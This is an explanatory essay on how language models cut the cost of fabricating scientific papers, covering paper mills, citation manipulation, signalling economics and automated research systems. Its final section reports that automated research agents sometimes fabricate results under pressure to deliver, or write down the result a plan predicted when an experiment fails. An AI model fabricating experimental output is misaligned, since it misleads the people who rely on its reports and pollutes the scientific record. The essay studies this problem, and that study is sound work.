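# Generative AI and the falling cost of fabricating scientific papers

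## Papers, citations and peer review before language models

A fabricated paper reports research that nobody did or results that nobody obtained. Scientists have long dealt with such papers, but writing a convincing one used to take work because the writer had to imitate the vocabulary, data and reference list of a real field. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do most of that imitation. How much this matters depends on what editors, reviewers and indexes checked before these models existed, which was less than most outsiders suppose.

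### From manuscript to citation

Suppose a hospital team gives a new blood-pressure drug to 60 patients and writes up what happened. The manuscript has an abstract (a summary), a description of the method, results with tables and figures, a discussion, and a list of references to earlier work. At this point nobody outside the team knows whether the 60 patients exist, and nobody is very likely to find out later. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) write in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* that science has become so complex and specialised that it relies on a "good-faith assumption" that everyone else is making a genuine contribution.

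The team may first post the manuscript on a preprint server, a public website for papers that have not gone through peer review. arXiv serves physics, mathematics and computing, and bioRxiv and medRxiv serve biology and medicine. Screening is light. Screeners mostly check that the document looks like a scientific paper and belongs to the field, and they do not verify that a study's patients exist. Labbé, Labbé and Portet mention in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature* that arXiv also runs software to catch computer-generated submissions.

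At a journal, an editor rejects plainly unsuitable papers and sends the rest to reviewers, usually two or three unpaid researchers from the same field. They judge whether the method suits the question and whether the conclusions follow from the results. They seldom see the raw data and almost never repeat the work. The authors revise, the reviewers may look again, and the editor decides. Because editors and reviewers judge a paper by reading it, they can catch a bad argument much more easily than competently invented data on 60 patients.

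Reviewers also vary greatly in how carefully they read, and the label "peer reviewed" doesn't show the difference. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) collected the dates on 1,078 articles in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier computing journal. The median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in the 2018 to 2020 volumes to 25 days in those of early 2021. One block of 30 papers had the same submission, revision and acceptance dates to within a day, a pattern the researchers could not explain by any normal editorial process.

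Peer review also depends heavily on the individual editor. PLOS ONE, a very large journal, names the editor who handled each paper, and Richardson and colleagues used this to flag 45 editors with anomalous records. These editors made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and had handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of the articles it later retracted (formally withdrew). Some of that concentration arises because retractions were one of the grounds for flagging. Still, more than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted.

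Once published, a paper enters the indexes, the databases people use to search the literature. Two commercial indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, evaluate journals that apply for inclusion and can drop them later. They evaluate journals rather than individual papers, so a fabricated paper in an accepted journal is indexed with the rest. Each drops roughly a hundred journals a year, about a tenth of the number of journals that carry suspected fakes. PubMed, the free biomedical index of the US National Library of Medicine, is built around MEDLINE, a list of journals from which the library also removes titles. OpenAlex, an open index, merges records from other sources, including university repositories and Crossref, the registry to which publishers send the details of their papers. When one index drops a journal, the papers that journal has already published can remain in another index.

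Google Scholar has looser requirements than any of these. It gathers documents from the web automatically and does not vet the research in them, so an entry shows only that its software found a file formatted like a paper. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* tell individual authors to upload a PDF with the title in large type at the top of the first page, the authors' names underneath, and a section headed "References" or "Bibliography" at the end. Search robots should then find the file within several weeks. A parser extracts the title, authors and references, and nobody enters or corrects the references by hand. A site should consist mainly of scholarly articles, but the *Publisher Support* page includes preprints, theses and technical reports in that category alongside peer-reviewed papers.

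*Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature*, an early search for computer-generated papers, reported that fakes had reached subscription indexes as well, although subscribers generally assume that paying for an index protects them from fake papers.

The last step is citation. When a later paper lists the blood-pressure study among its references, the study's citation count goes up by one, and universities and funders use such counts to judge researchers. Somebody can list a study without reading it, and some references exist only to be counted. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (Besançon, 2025) describes groups of authors who cite one another to excess, references in white type that parsers detect but readers can't see, and "sneaked references", which are missing from the article but included in the data that the journal sends to Crossref. Rediff's *Study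 Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) covers an analysis of over 33,000 articles in cancer journals, which found that the suspect papers had unusually many citations and few readers.

Citations can also spread fake papers beyond academia. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers connected to one suspected seller of fraudulent research. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited them.

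After publication, readers can post doubts on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and journals sometimes retract papers. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology who works with retraction records, told ERR News in *Effect of research paper mills enough to start affecting LLM query results* that journals currently retract about two papers per thousand a year. He added that this rate shows how much is being cleaned up but gives little indication of how much remains.

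### Four kinds of paper that look alike

Arguments about AI in science often group together papers that have little in common, and the blood-pressure study can help distinguish them. If the study had no patients, or if it had 60 and the authors changed the patients' readings, the paper is fabricated, whether a person or a program wrote the text.

If the team did treat the patients and then used a language model to tidy up the paper's English, the paper is AI-assisted, but the research is still real.

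A paper can be honest but weak. For example, a team might treat patients with a drug and write every word of the paper itself, but have no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the drug did anything. Journals publish many such papers. They mislead readers, as fabricated papers do, but their authors reported what they did, so a critic can find the flaw by reading the paper.

A program might take an existing database of patient records, run an analysis and write the paper with hardly any human help. If the program ran the analysis and the paper gives the actual output, the paper is automated but reports real work, and it may be good or bad like any other. If the program made up the output, the paper is fabricated.

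A reader cannot tell from the text which of these it is. Besançon points out that researchers who are not native English speakers have good reason to polish their writing with language models, which makes it hard to tell whether a model helped with an article or wrote all of it. Even a perfect detector of machine-written prose would not show whether anybody did the research, which is the more important question.

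### Nonsense, synonyms and papers for sale

In 2005 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released SCIgen, the first well-known program for writing fake papers. It produces random computer-science papers with graphs and citations. It uses a hand-written context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace each placeholder with words or further placeholders until only words remain. One rule for an opening sentence has placeholders for a research activity, an adjective and a type of problem, and the program fills each at random from a list of jargon. The students wrote on MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* page that they aimed for amusement "rather than coherence".

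The students sent two SCIgen papers to a conference with a reputation for accepting anything. The organisers rejected one and accepted the other, "Rooter", but MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals* records that it went in as a non-reviewed paper, so the hoax proved little about peer review. A later case was worse, because the papers were in conference proceedings that had supposedly been peer reviewed. In February 2014, Physics Today's *More than 120 fake science papers removed from databases* reported that the publishers Springer and IEEE were taking down some 120 SCIgen papers after Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, pointed them out.

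Yet software can easily detect SCIgen text. Labbé and colleagues counted an average of about 1,540 different words per 10,000 words of it, compared with about 2,180 in real computer-science papers, and its sentences are shorter and more uniform. Such papers were also rare. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* estimates that there were 75 per million papers in computing, based on 243 found at 19 publishers. The publishers had formally retracted 12 of the 243 and silently removed 34. They still offered the other 197, some for a fee. Some of the nonsense papers cited genuine work, which added to real researchers' citation counts.

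In a second method, the forger copies a real paper's text and runs it through a paraphrasing tool, which swaps words for synonyms so that plagiarism software finds no match. The tool does not recognise technical terms, so it changes "artificial intelligence" to "counterfeit consciousness" and "signal to noise" to "flag to clamor". Cabanac and colleagues named these "tortured phrases" in 2021, when they could only guess that translation, rewriting or text-generation software had produced them. The phrases help identify suspect papers because even a researcher with weak English knows the standard terms in their own field.

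Guillaume Cabanac built the Problematic Paper Screener to look for such phrases. According to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener*, the tool searches 130 million publications every week and has contributed to more than 1,000 retractions. A single match is weak evidence, because a phrase like "enormous information" can be an innocent choice of words. The screener's public page, IRIT's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, so lists only articles with at least five matches or one blatant one. These make up about 3% of the articles with any match, and people then check them by hand. Besançon found 6,583 IEEE papers among the screener's results for tortured phrases. He reported a few hundred of them, and most of those remained in print.

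Paper mills turned all this into a business. Anna Abalkina, who studies them at the Freie Universität Berlin, defines them as companies that organise the writing of fraudulent manuscripts on demand and sell co-authorship of them. In a *Nature* article excerpted by infoDOCKET (2025), she estimates that one Russian mill earned $6.5 million from authorship slots offered between 2019 and 2021, and that the whole industry earns, conservatively, hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

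Prices for authorship are fairly public. Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (*BuyTheBy*, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven paper mills in countries from India to Latvia. Asking prices for first authorship of an article ranged from $57 to $5,631, with a median of $788, and the median for fifth authorship was $420. About two thirds of the advertisements mention Scopus, so the index entry is a large part of what customers are paying for. The sample is not systematic, and the researchers did not try to match the advertisements to published papers, although earlier work had done so for some mill advertisements. A 2013 investigation found a Chinese firm asking between $1,600 and $26,300, but in a different market, so the two sets of prices do not establish a trend.

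Scientific authorship is easy to buy. In September 2026, journalists at ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster, invented an IT specialist and wrote to seven sellers they had found on Facebook. According to Il Foglio's *The market for scientific authorship. What are ‘paper mills’?* (2026), five replied within half an hour, and more than twenty offers followed, priced from $200 to $800. The most expensive promised publication within twenty days. One seller said by phone that payment was due only after a journal had accepted the manuscript.

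A promise like that requires some influence over journals. One business in the study by Richardson and colleagues, the Academic Research and Development Association, has listed 188 journals on its website since 2018 as places where it can guarantee publication. One of them, a journal on HIV/AIDS care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts. Scopus indexed 39 of the listed journals in 2020 and later dropped 13 of those (a third), compared with 0.5% of its journals in general. The business replaced dropped journals on its list with new ones.

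The same study has the best-known estimate of growth. Its corpus of 32,786 suspected paper-mill papers, compiled from experts' lists, has been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retracted papers and 15 years for all scientific papers. At those rates, suspected mill output quadruples in three years while the literature grows by about 15%. The corpus is small next to the 5.6 million articles that journals and conferences published in 2020 alone. It also includes only papers that somebody caught, so the count can rise because more people are looking, even if fraud does not increase. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that fraud may always have been widespread, and report that most experts think the great majority of mill papers remain undetected. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers that the team could trace in OpenAlex.

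In a separate check on cancer research, *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) trained a text classifier on the titles and abstracts of retracted mill papers and ran it over the field's output since 1999. The share it flagged rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to over 16% in 2022, according to Business Standard's *AI analysis shows fake studies may be flooding cancer research worldwide* (2026). A flag means only that the wording resembles a mill's, and honest authors can also write to a template, so 16% is not a rate of fraud. The rise is still hard to dismiss, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022. Of the 2,213 articles that Richardson and colleagues found sharing duplicated images with one another, 97.7% had appeared by 2021.

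People fabricated papers before language models, but the models make readable fabrications much cheaper. SCIgen was free but wrote gibberish, and a customer who wanted something readable had to pay a paper mill hundreds of dollars to put one name on it. A language model costs very little and uses the right technical terms rather than substitutes like "flag to clamor". It cannot supply a friendly editor, which is presumably part of what the mills charge for, but a forger who only wants to appear in Google Scholar has never needed one.

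## Publication volume as a costly signal of research effort

Someone who finds forty papers in favour of a treatment usually concludes that many people have studied it. That conclusion depends on papers being hard to produce without doing the research. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, an observable act that is informative because it is too difficult for those who lack the quality it signals. The standard account, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), concerns hiring but applies to papers with few changes.

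### When papers separate researchers from fakers

Spence imagined an employer who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. His example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. Education doesn't make either group more productive, but each unit costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain bar and 1 to everyone else. If the bar is 1.5 units, reaching it costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75. Since reaching it raises pay by 1, only the more productive workers do so. Any bar between 1 and 2 units lets the employer tell the two groups apart perfectly.

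An employer can use education to tell the two groups apart only because it costs one group more than the other. If the cost were the same, both groups would make the same choice. Even then, employers might still demand it. Spence showed that a qualification can be a stable job requirement without distinguishing anyone, because each applicant who skips it loses more in wages than they save.

Let R be the reward an author can expect for publishing one more paper, in the form of a promotion, bonus or grant money. Papers distinguish real researchers from fakers only while a real paper costs less than R to produce and a fake costs more. If R is $10,000, an author gains $4,000 from a real paper that costs $6,000 but loses $5,000 on a fake that costs $15,000.

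Faking a paper can cost more than doing the research, even though inventing 60 patients has always taken less labour than treating them. The cost of faking also includes the skill to write convincingly about an unfamiliar field and the expected loss from being caught, which for an established researcher could be a career. These costs vary from person to person. For many people they were below R long before ChatGPT, or paper mills would have had no customers, so the separation was never complete. *Honest signaling in academic publishing* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2021) applied signalling theory to journal submissions and found that differences in what authors stand to gain can also keep them honest.

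As the cost of faking a paper falls towards zero, more people fake, because once a fake costs less than R, only conscience and the fear of exposure hold them back. Each faker can also produce more papers. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models authors whose output doubles when the cost of a paper halves. A careful paper costs the writing plus the independent work, while a paper that simply adopts an AI's answer costs only the writing. AI lowers only the cost of writing. If a tenth of authors take the shortcut, and writing and independent work start out costing the same, Kuhle's formula puts the shortcut papers at 18% of the literature. Their share rises to 55% if writing falls to a tenth of its original cost, and to 92% if it falls to a hundredth, even with no increase in the number of authors taking the shortcut. Real authors face other limits, such as colleagues who would notice somebody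 publishing a paper a day, so the exact figures matter less than the direction.

Readers who know that some papers are fabricated should value unchecked papers less. If half of all papers are fabricated and nobody can tell which, a university that valued a genuine paper at $10,000 should value an unchecked one at $5,000. A researcher who spends $6,000 on a real study then loses money, while one who fabricates a paper for almost nothing still profits. If money were the only motive, honest researchers would leave first, though most of them presumably have other reasons for doing research.

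### How much a supporting paper is worth

Some readers don't care about careers and only want to know whether a drug works. For them, the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence gives them no reason to become more or less confident in the claim.

Suppose that a genuine paper supports the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The 0.3 allows for chance results and honest mistakes. A fabricated paper always supports the claim, because its author decided the result in advance. If a share f of the papers is fabricated, the likelihood ratio of one supporting paper is

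(0.8 × (1 − f) + f) / (0.3 × (1 − f) + f).

If half the papers are fabricated, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.65, or 1.38. The ratios for independent papers multiply, so ten papers with this ratio have a combined ratio of about 26.

| Fabricated share | One supporting paper | Ten supporting papers | Probability the claim is true after ten, from even odds | Supporting papers needed to equal ten genuine ones |
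|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.67 | about 18,000 | 99.99% | 10 |
| 50% | 1.38 | 26 | 96% | about 30 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.7 | 63% | about 187 |

If 50% of papers are fabricated, the evidence is weakened less than one might expect, and a reader who knows the share can compensate by consulting more papers. At 90%, ten papers barely change a sensible reader's view, but someone who wrongly believes all ten are genuine will still treat them as near proof.

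In this example, fabricated papers always support the claim, so any paper that contradicts it must be genuine and counts 3.5 to 1 against the claim, whatever share of papers is fabricated. When that share is 90%, it takes about 24 supporting papers to balance one contrary paper. Contrary papers keep this weight only until forgers start writing them too.

The figures 0.8 and 0.3 are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that readers can't tell which papers are fabricated but know what share are. It also assumes that this share is the same whether the claim is true or false, which won't hold if sellers of useless products commission more fabricated papers. A third assumption is that journals publish contrary results as readily as supporting ones, but they often don't. The most important assumption is that each paper is fabricated or genuine independently of the others. Suppose instead there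 is a 50% chance that one paper mill wrote all ten papers and a 50% chance that all ten are genuine. The fabricated share is still 50% on average, but the likelihood ratio of ten supporting papers drops from 26 to 1.1, because a mill would produce ten supporting papers whether or not the claim is true.

### Output after language models

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of how language models changed scientists' output. The team collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, a repository for the social sciences, law and the humanities. To find papers written with a model's help, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the rewrites and the originals.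 They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract looked machine-assisted, and compared adopters' monthly output with that of similar non-adopters. They left out core AI research, which was growing rapidly anyway.

After researchers adopted generative AI, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to non-adopters. The gains were larger for researchers who, judging by their names and institutions, probably found English harder. Increases ranged from 23.7% for authors on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for authors on bioRxiv with Asian names at institutions in Asia. Much of the increase may therefore come from real researchers who now spend less time writing in a second language.

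Kusumegi and colleagues also found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among preprints with no sign of language-model use, but a lower chance among model-assisted ones. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. The reversal held for other measures of style, including promotional language. It also appeared in the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference that releases its reviews, where the researchers used reviewers' scores in place of publication.

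They also found a benefit in adopters' references, which included 11.9% more books than before, were somewhat more recent, and were no more concentrated on famous work.

This is good evidence that elaborate prose no longer helps an editor spot a strong paper. It is much weaker evidence about fabrication, because the detector only picks up a model's wording. Publication is also an imperfect proxy for quality. Reviewers may dislike text that sounds like a chatbot even when the work is sound, and a preprint from spring 2024 had little time to reach a journal, although the researchers controlled for the month of posting. The study also does not establish cause. Researchers chose when to start using a model, and someone with three projects to write up has more reason to try one and more abstracts for the detector to flag. The detector also misses heavily edited text and cannot identify which co-author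 used the model. The data end in June 2024, before the release of reasoning models that can do far more than polish a paragraph.

Submissions have grown faster since then. According to publishers' figures collected by Achim (2026) in *The Verification Bottleneck*, Elsevier received about 20% more articles in 2025 than in 2024, Springer Nature received over 30% more, and submissions to arXiv rose by 14.3%. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 230,322 arXiv submissions from January to August 2026, 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025. By comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by roughly 4 to 6% a year for much of the twentieth century.

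Mathematics grew faster still, by 33.5%, and the share of its authors with at least ten papers in those eight months rose from 0.21% to 0.49%. Nee and colleagues found that mathematics pulled away from the other fields only in 2026, which suggests that the cause was models becoming good at mathematics rather than at prose. Consistent with this, the 2026 review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a count of mathematics preprints whose authors disclosed that AI had done a substantive part of the work. Their share was about 1% in March 2026 and 14% five months later. Much of the extra volume may be real mathematics, since a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who found it, but volume is now a weaker sign of how many hours people spent on a problem.

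In *More Versus Better, Part III*, Organization Science reports that its submissions have risen by 42% since the launch of ChatGPT, mainly because of AI-generated text of lower quality than human writing. Its editors reject the great majority of AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, but someone still has to look at each one.

### Job applications, where effort can be measured

Nobody knows how many hours went into those 2.1 million preprints, but effort on job applications has been measured almost directly. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people hire freelancers for short tasks. The site records clicks, so they could time each worker from opening a job post to submitting a written proposal. They had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, based mostly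 on how closely it fitted the job.

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote one that fitted the job better, even among applications by the same worker. Employers valued this, and an improvement of one standard deviation in the fit score raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets between $30 and $250. The average proposal took only a minute and a half, so a signal can take little effort and still be informative, provided that it takes good workers less effort than bad ones.

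By 2024 the same improvement was worth about $15, and the score no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the website's AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less time. The average number of applications per job had risen from 29 to 63.

Galdin and Silbert simulated a complete loss of the signal by removing written proposals from a model of the earlier market. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The fall from $26 to $15 was not simulated.

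Science probably adjusts more slowly than the freelance market. An employer finds out within days whether a freelancer's code works, but someone who relies on a study of 60 patients may never find out that the patients didn't exist. People also don't automatically discount writing that AI could have produced. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 people to judge the senders of emails in imagined situations. Participants who knew that AI had written the message judged the sender harshly. Those who were told nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as if a person had written every word, even though 46% of the participants had used such tools for messages in the previous two weeks. The participants were not scientists reading papers, but a reviewer who isn't thinking about AI might well make the same mistake.

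A signal can survive for a time after it becomes cheaper to imitate. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own to employers who cannot tell the difference. While AI output still costs something, less able workers buy some of it, and the most able respond by submitting more. Employers can still rank everybody, but the standard is higher, and unless AI is very cheap, the best workers put in more effort than before. The academic equivalent would be a job that used to require five papers and now requires ten, with the hiring committee learning no more about the candidates than it did before.

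The result changes as AI gets cheaper, with effort in the model falling to zero as the price approaches zero. If workers can also sell their output to others, the link between effort and submitted work breaks sooner, once AI is abundant. Paper mills already sell authorship in roughly this way. The model assumes that everyone is equally good at using AI, and differences in that skill would make the ranking even less clear.

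### The cost of checking

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that what matters is the ratio of the cost of producing a paper to the cost of verifying it, meaning the time, skill and money needed to find out whether its claims hold. Peer review, citation and journal prestige developed partly to filter out unreliable papers, but they worked only because writing a plausible paper took expertise and time. Language models have made plausible papers easy to produce without making them comparably easy to check.

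Suppose a field has 10,000 hours of reviewing time a year and a proper check takes five hours, so it can check 2,000 papers. If 4,000 arrive, reviewers must either halve the time they spend on each or leave half unchecked, even if every extra paper is honest.

Ma doubts that better AI will fix this by itself. Paper mills can keep using unreliable models however good the best ones become. One improvement in generation also lets a single person produce many more papers, while every reader who wants to check a paper must still trace its claims back to the evidence. This second point is less certain, because machines can check formal proofs and runnable code much more easily than an argument in prose. In Kuhle's model, the outcome depends on whether writing or checking gets easier faster, and if checking does, readers check more papers than before. For the blood-pressure study, though, Ma's conclusion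 seems right even with a perfect AI reviewer, because reading the paper cannot show that the 60 patients existed.

In Kuhle's model, readers who can't check everything ignore authors with poor reputations, trust those with excellent ones and check only the people in between. As papers become easier to write, this middle group shrinks until readers choose which papers to use by reputation alone. Something like this already happens in peer review. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper that carried a Nobel laureate's name, against 65% when the same paper carried only the junior co-author's name. Honest newcomers would therefore bear much of the harm if publication volume stopped signaling effort.

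In Achim's model, the root of the problem is that an editor can't observe quality directly, not the number of papers. The editor instead uses a project's ambition to tell strong researchers from weak ones, who find ambitious work hard to imitate. As papers become easier to produce, the editor has to demand increasingly ambitious work to keep the two groups apart, and that work takes longer to review. Past a certain point, verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even though the editor makes the best possible decisions. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier production would do no harm and could increase verified knowledge.

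Honest researchers may also put less effort into making their claims sound. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models researchers who divide their effort between making claims that would survive a check and making the work look good. The less often anyone checks and the easier it is to make work look good, the less effort they put into the claims, and beyond a threshold they put in none. These models are all theoretical, and no one has measured how close any real field is to their thresholds.

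### Was volume ever worth much?

Counting papers was a bad way to judge researchers long before 2022. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, the Leiden Manifesto and the Hong Kong Principles, which all recommend that institutions assess the content of research. This is good advice, since a researcher can split one study into five papers. But a reader who wants to know whether a drug works is using the papers to judge the drug, and a mediocre signal can still be very useful for that. In the example above, if 10% of the papers were fabricated, ten independent supporting papers would still have a likelihood ratio of about 2,900. The flaws in paper counts mean that the ratio started below 18,000, but a fall to 1.7 would still do harm. There is no evidence that any whole field is near the 90% fabrication rate that would cause such a fall.

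A deeper objection is that effort does not guarantee truth, since a team can work for years and be wrong. If a field's methods were so poor that genuine studies supported true and false claims equally often, its papers would have a likelihood ratio of 1 even if none were fabricated. Evidence can also be produced with hardly any effort, as when a program runs a sound analysis of real data in ten minutes. A paper is evidence when its result would probably have been different had the claim been false. Effort was a useful proxy for this because people who went to the trouble of a study usually let the data decide the result. The thesis is best read as a claim about this proxy. Papers produced with little effort are not necessarily worthless, but a reader can no longer infer from the number of papers that anyone investigated the claim.

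The strongest objection is that writing was only a small part of the cost of much research. A clinical trial needs patients, nurses and drugs, and an astronomical survey needs a telescope. Suppose a trial takes 10,000 hours of work, including 300 hours of writing. A language model that does all the writing cuts the work of a real trial by 3%, so it will hardly lead to more real trials. Writing is a larger share of the work in theoretical and computational fields. If language models caused the 36% rise on arXiv and authors worked the same hours as before, each paper took about a quarter less time.

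The expense of running a clinical trial protects readers only if a fraudster must bear it too, and one who invents the patients doesn't. A language model can now do most of the work that inventing a trial used to require. The signal survives where someone can check the physical work. A hospital can confirm that it treated the patients, and an observatory can confirm where its telescope was pointing on a given night. The hospital's record or the observing log is then the costly signal, and the number of papers adds little to it. Online surveys and measurements from laboratories that nobody will visit often have no such outside record, which leaves readers with only the paper to judge by.

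## How a language model produces a whole paper and what it costs

A language model can write up a blood-pressure trial but can't treat the 60 patients in it. But if people connect it to programs that search databases and run code, it can do nearly everything a purely computational study needs. Papers with and without a real experiment behind them can look the same, and both are now cheap to produce.

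### The stages of production

Automated systems mostly follow the same order as a human research project. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes the best-known system, The AI Scientist. A user names a subfield of machine learning. The system proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan, then searches the literature and drops any that are too close to existing work. It writes code, runs it, fixes it when it crashes and tries variations. It graphs the results, and another model checks the graphs for faults such as missing labels. It then writes the paper section by section from its notes, searching for works to cite as it goes, and an automated reviewer scores the result. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

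A model can fabricate material at any stage, but this does the most damage at the experiment because every later stage uses the resulting numbers. The graphs and text look equally good whether a program computed those numbers or the model made them up. A model that inspects the graphs can detect an unlabelled axis, but not whether anyone ran the experiment.

Someone who uses an AI system to write a whole paper can release a fabricated one without knowing it. *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (IO+, 2026) mentions an independent test in which 42% of The AI Scientist's experiments failed because of coding errors. When an experiment fails, a system can report the failure, drop the result, or write down the result that the plan predicted. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems up to June 2026, concluded that even leading models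 still fabricate results under pressure to deliver. It also describes code that runs without errors but carries out the wrong method.

Self-review catches some of this, but not reliably. The AI Scientist's reviewer combines five model-written reviews into one verdict, and Yamada and colleagues compared its verdicts with real conference decisions. Its accuracy, averaged over accepted and rejected papers, was 69%. Human reviewers scored 66% in an experiment where a different conference sent the same papers to two committees. But the automated reviewer would have accepted 45% of the papers the conference had rejected, against 17% for the human committees. The automated reviewer also reads only the finished manuscript.

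### Text with no research behind it

The cheapest kind of fabricated paper involves no experiment. Given a topic, a model writes an abstract, method, results and discussion in the right technical vocabulary. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long, so a 6,000-word paper is about 8,000 tokens. At $20 per million tokens, that costs 16 cents.

A forger who stops there has no code, raw data or ethics approval to show, but reviewers seldom ask for raw data, so this is less of an obstacle than it should be. In medicine and laboratory science, a model working alone can produce little more than this kind of paper. It can analyse measurements that people have already collected, but if the paper needs new ones, a person has to take them or the model has to invent them.

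### Real data, formulaic analysis

Some papers use real data but still add very little. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) has interview and examination data on thousands of Americans that anyone can download. An author can pick one measurement, such as the level of a substance in the blood, and one condition, such as depression, and test whether they are correlated. The survey contains thousands of such pairs, and the paper on one pair can serve as a template for the next.

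In *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (*PLOS Biology*, 2025), Suchak and colleagues searched for papers of this single-factor type and found 341. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 by 9 October. The counts suggest that language models sped up production, but they don't prove it. The rise began before ChatGPT, which came out late in 2022, and a person with a template and statistical software can also write these papers quickly.

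The main problem is that associations can appear by chance. If a program tests 1,000 pairs that have no real connection, about 50 will pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and an author can publish those and never mention the rest. When Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for multiple tests to 28 of the papers on depression, only 13 of the 28 associations stayed significant. They also found that some authors used only part of the survey's years without giving a reason, which would let them choose the years in which an association happens to appear.

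A single planned test that detects a real link 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 16. If an author instead tries 20 independent ways of analysing the data and publishes whichever one finds a link, a link that doesn't exist will produce a publishable result 64% of the time, so the ratio can't be higher than about 1.6. Nothing in such a paper has to be fabricated. The participants exist, and a critic can download the same data and repeat the analysis, which no one can do for 60 imaginary patients.

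### Automated research with real experiments

The AI Scientist does run its experiments, and Yamada and colleagues tested whether its papers could pass human review. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three to a workshop at the ICLR 2025 conference. The workshop reviewed 43 papers, and the reviewers knew that some came from an AI but not which. One of the AI papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, while the other two fell below it. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the highest-scoring one, but the team withdrew it as planned.

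This was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass a standard peer review, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. At that rate, three average submissions would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, though they changed none of the text or code. The team judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. They list the system's common faults as naive ideas, incorrect implementations, weak methods, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. In the system's favour, the accepted paper reported that an idea had not worked, which a system that simply invented successes would not have done.

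Later systems repair many of those faults. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave an automated system 30 ICLR papers with their code, 25 of them rejected and five borderline. Over five rounds, the system edited the code, ran new experiments and rewrote the paper, while an AI reviewer judged each version without seeing the earlier ones. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or thin evidence, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. It resolved so few of the latter partly because it had instructions to leave each paper's central contribution alone.

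The size of the improvement is less clear. An automated reviewer that had no part in the revisions gave the originals an average score of 5.50 and the best version of each paper an average of 6.15. Picking the best of several noisy scores would raise the average somewhat even if the papers had not improved. Vats and colleagues give individual results for ten randomly chosen papers. This reviewer's score rose for seven of them, fell for two and stayed the same for one.

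Even so, the result weakens a signal that reviewers rely on. Vats and colleagues had a model sort the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers, and 48% of the rejections were due to execution alone. Reviewers could once take an extra set of experiments as a sign that somebody had spent weeks on a project, but now a program may have produced it overnight on one graphics processor.

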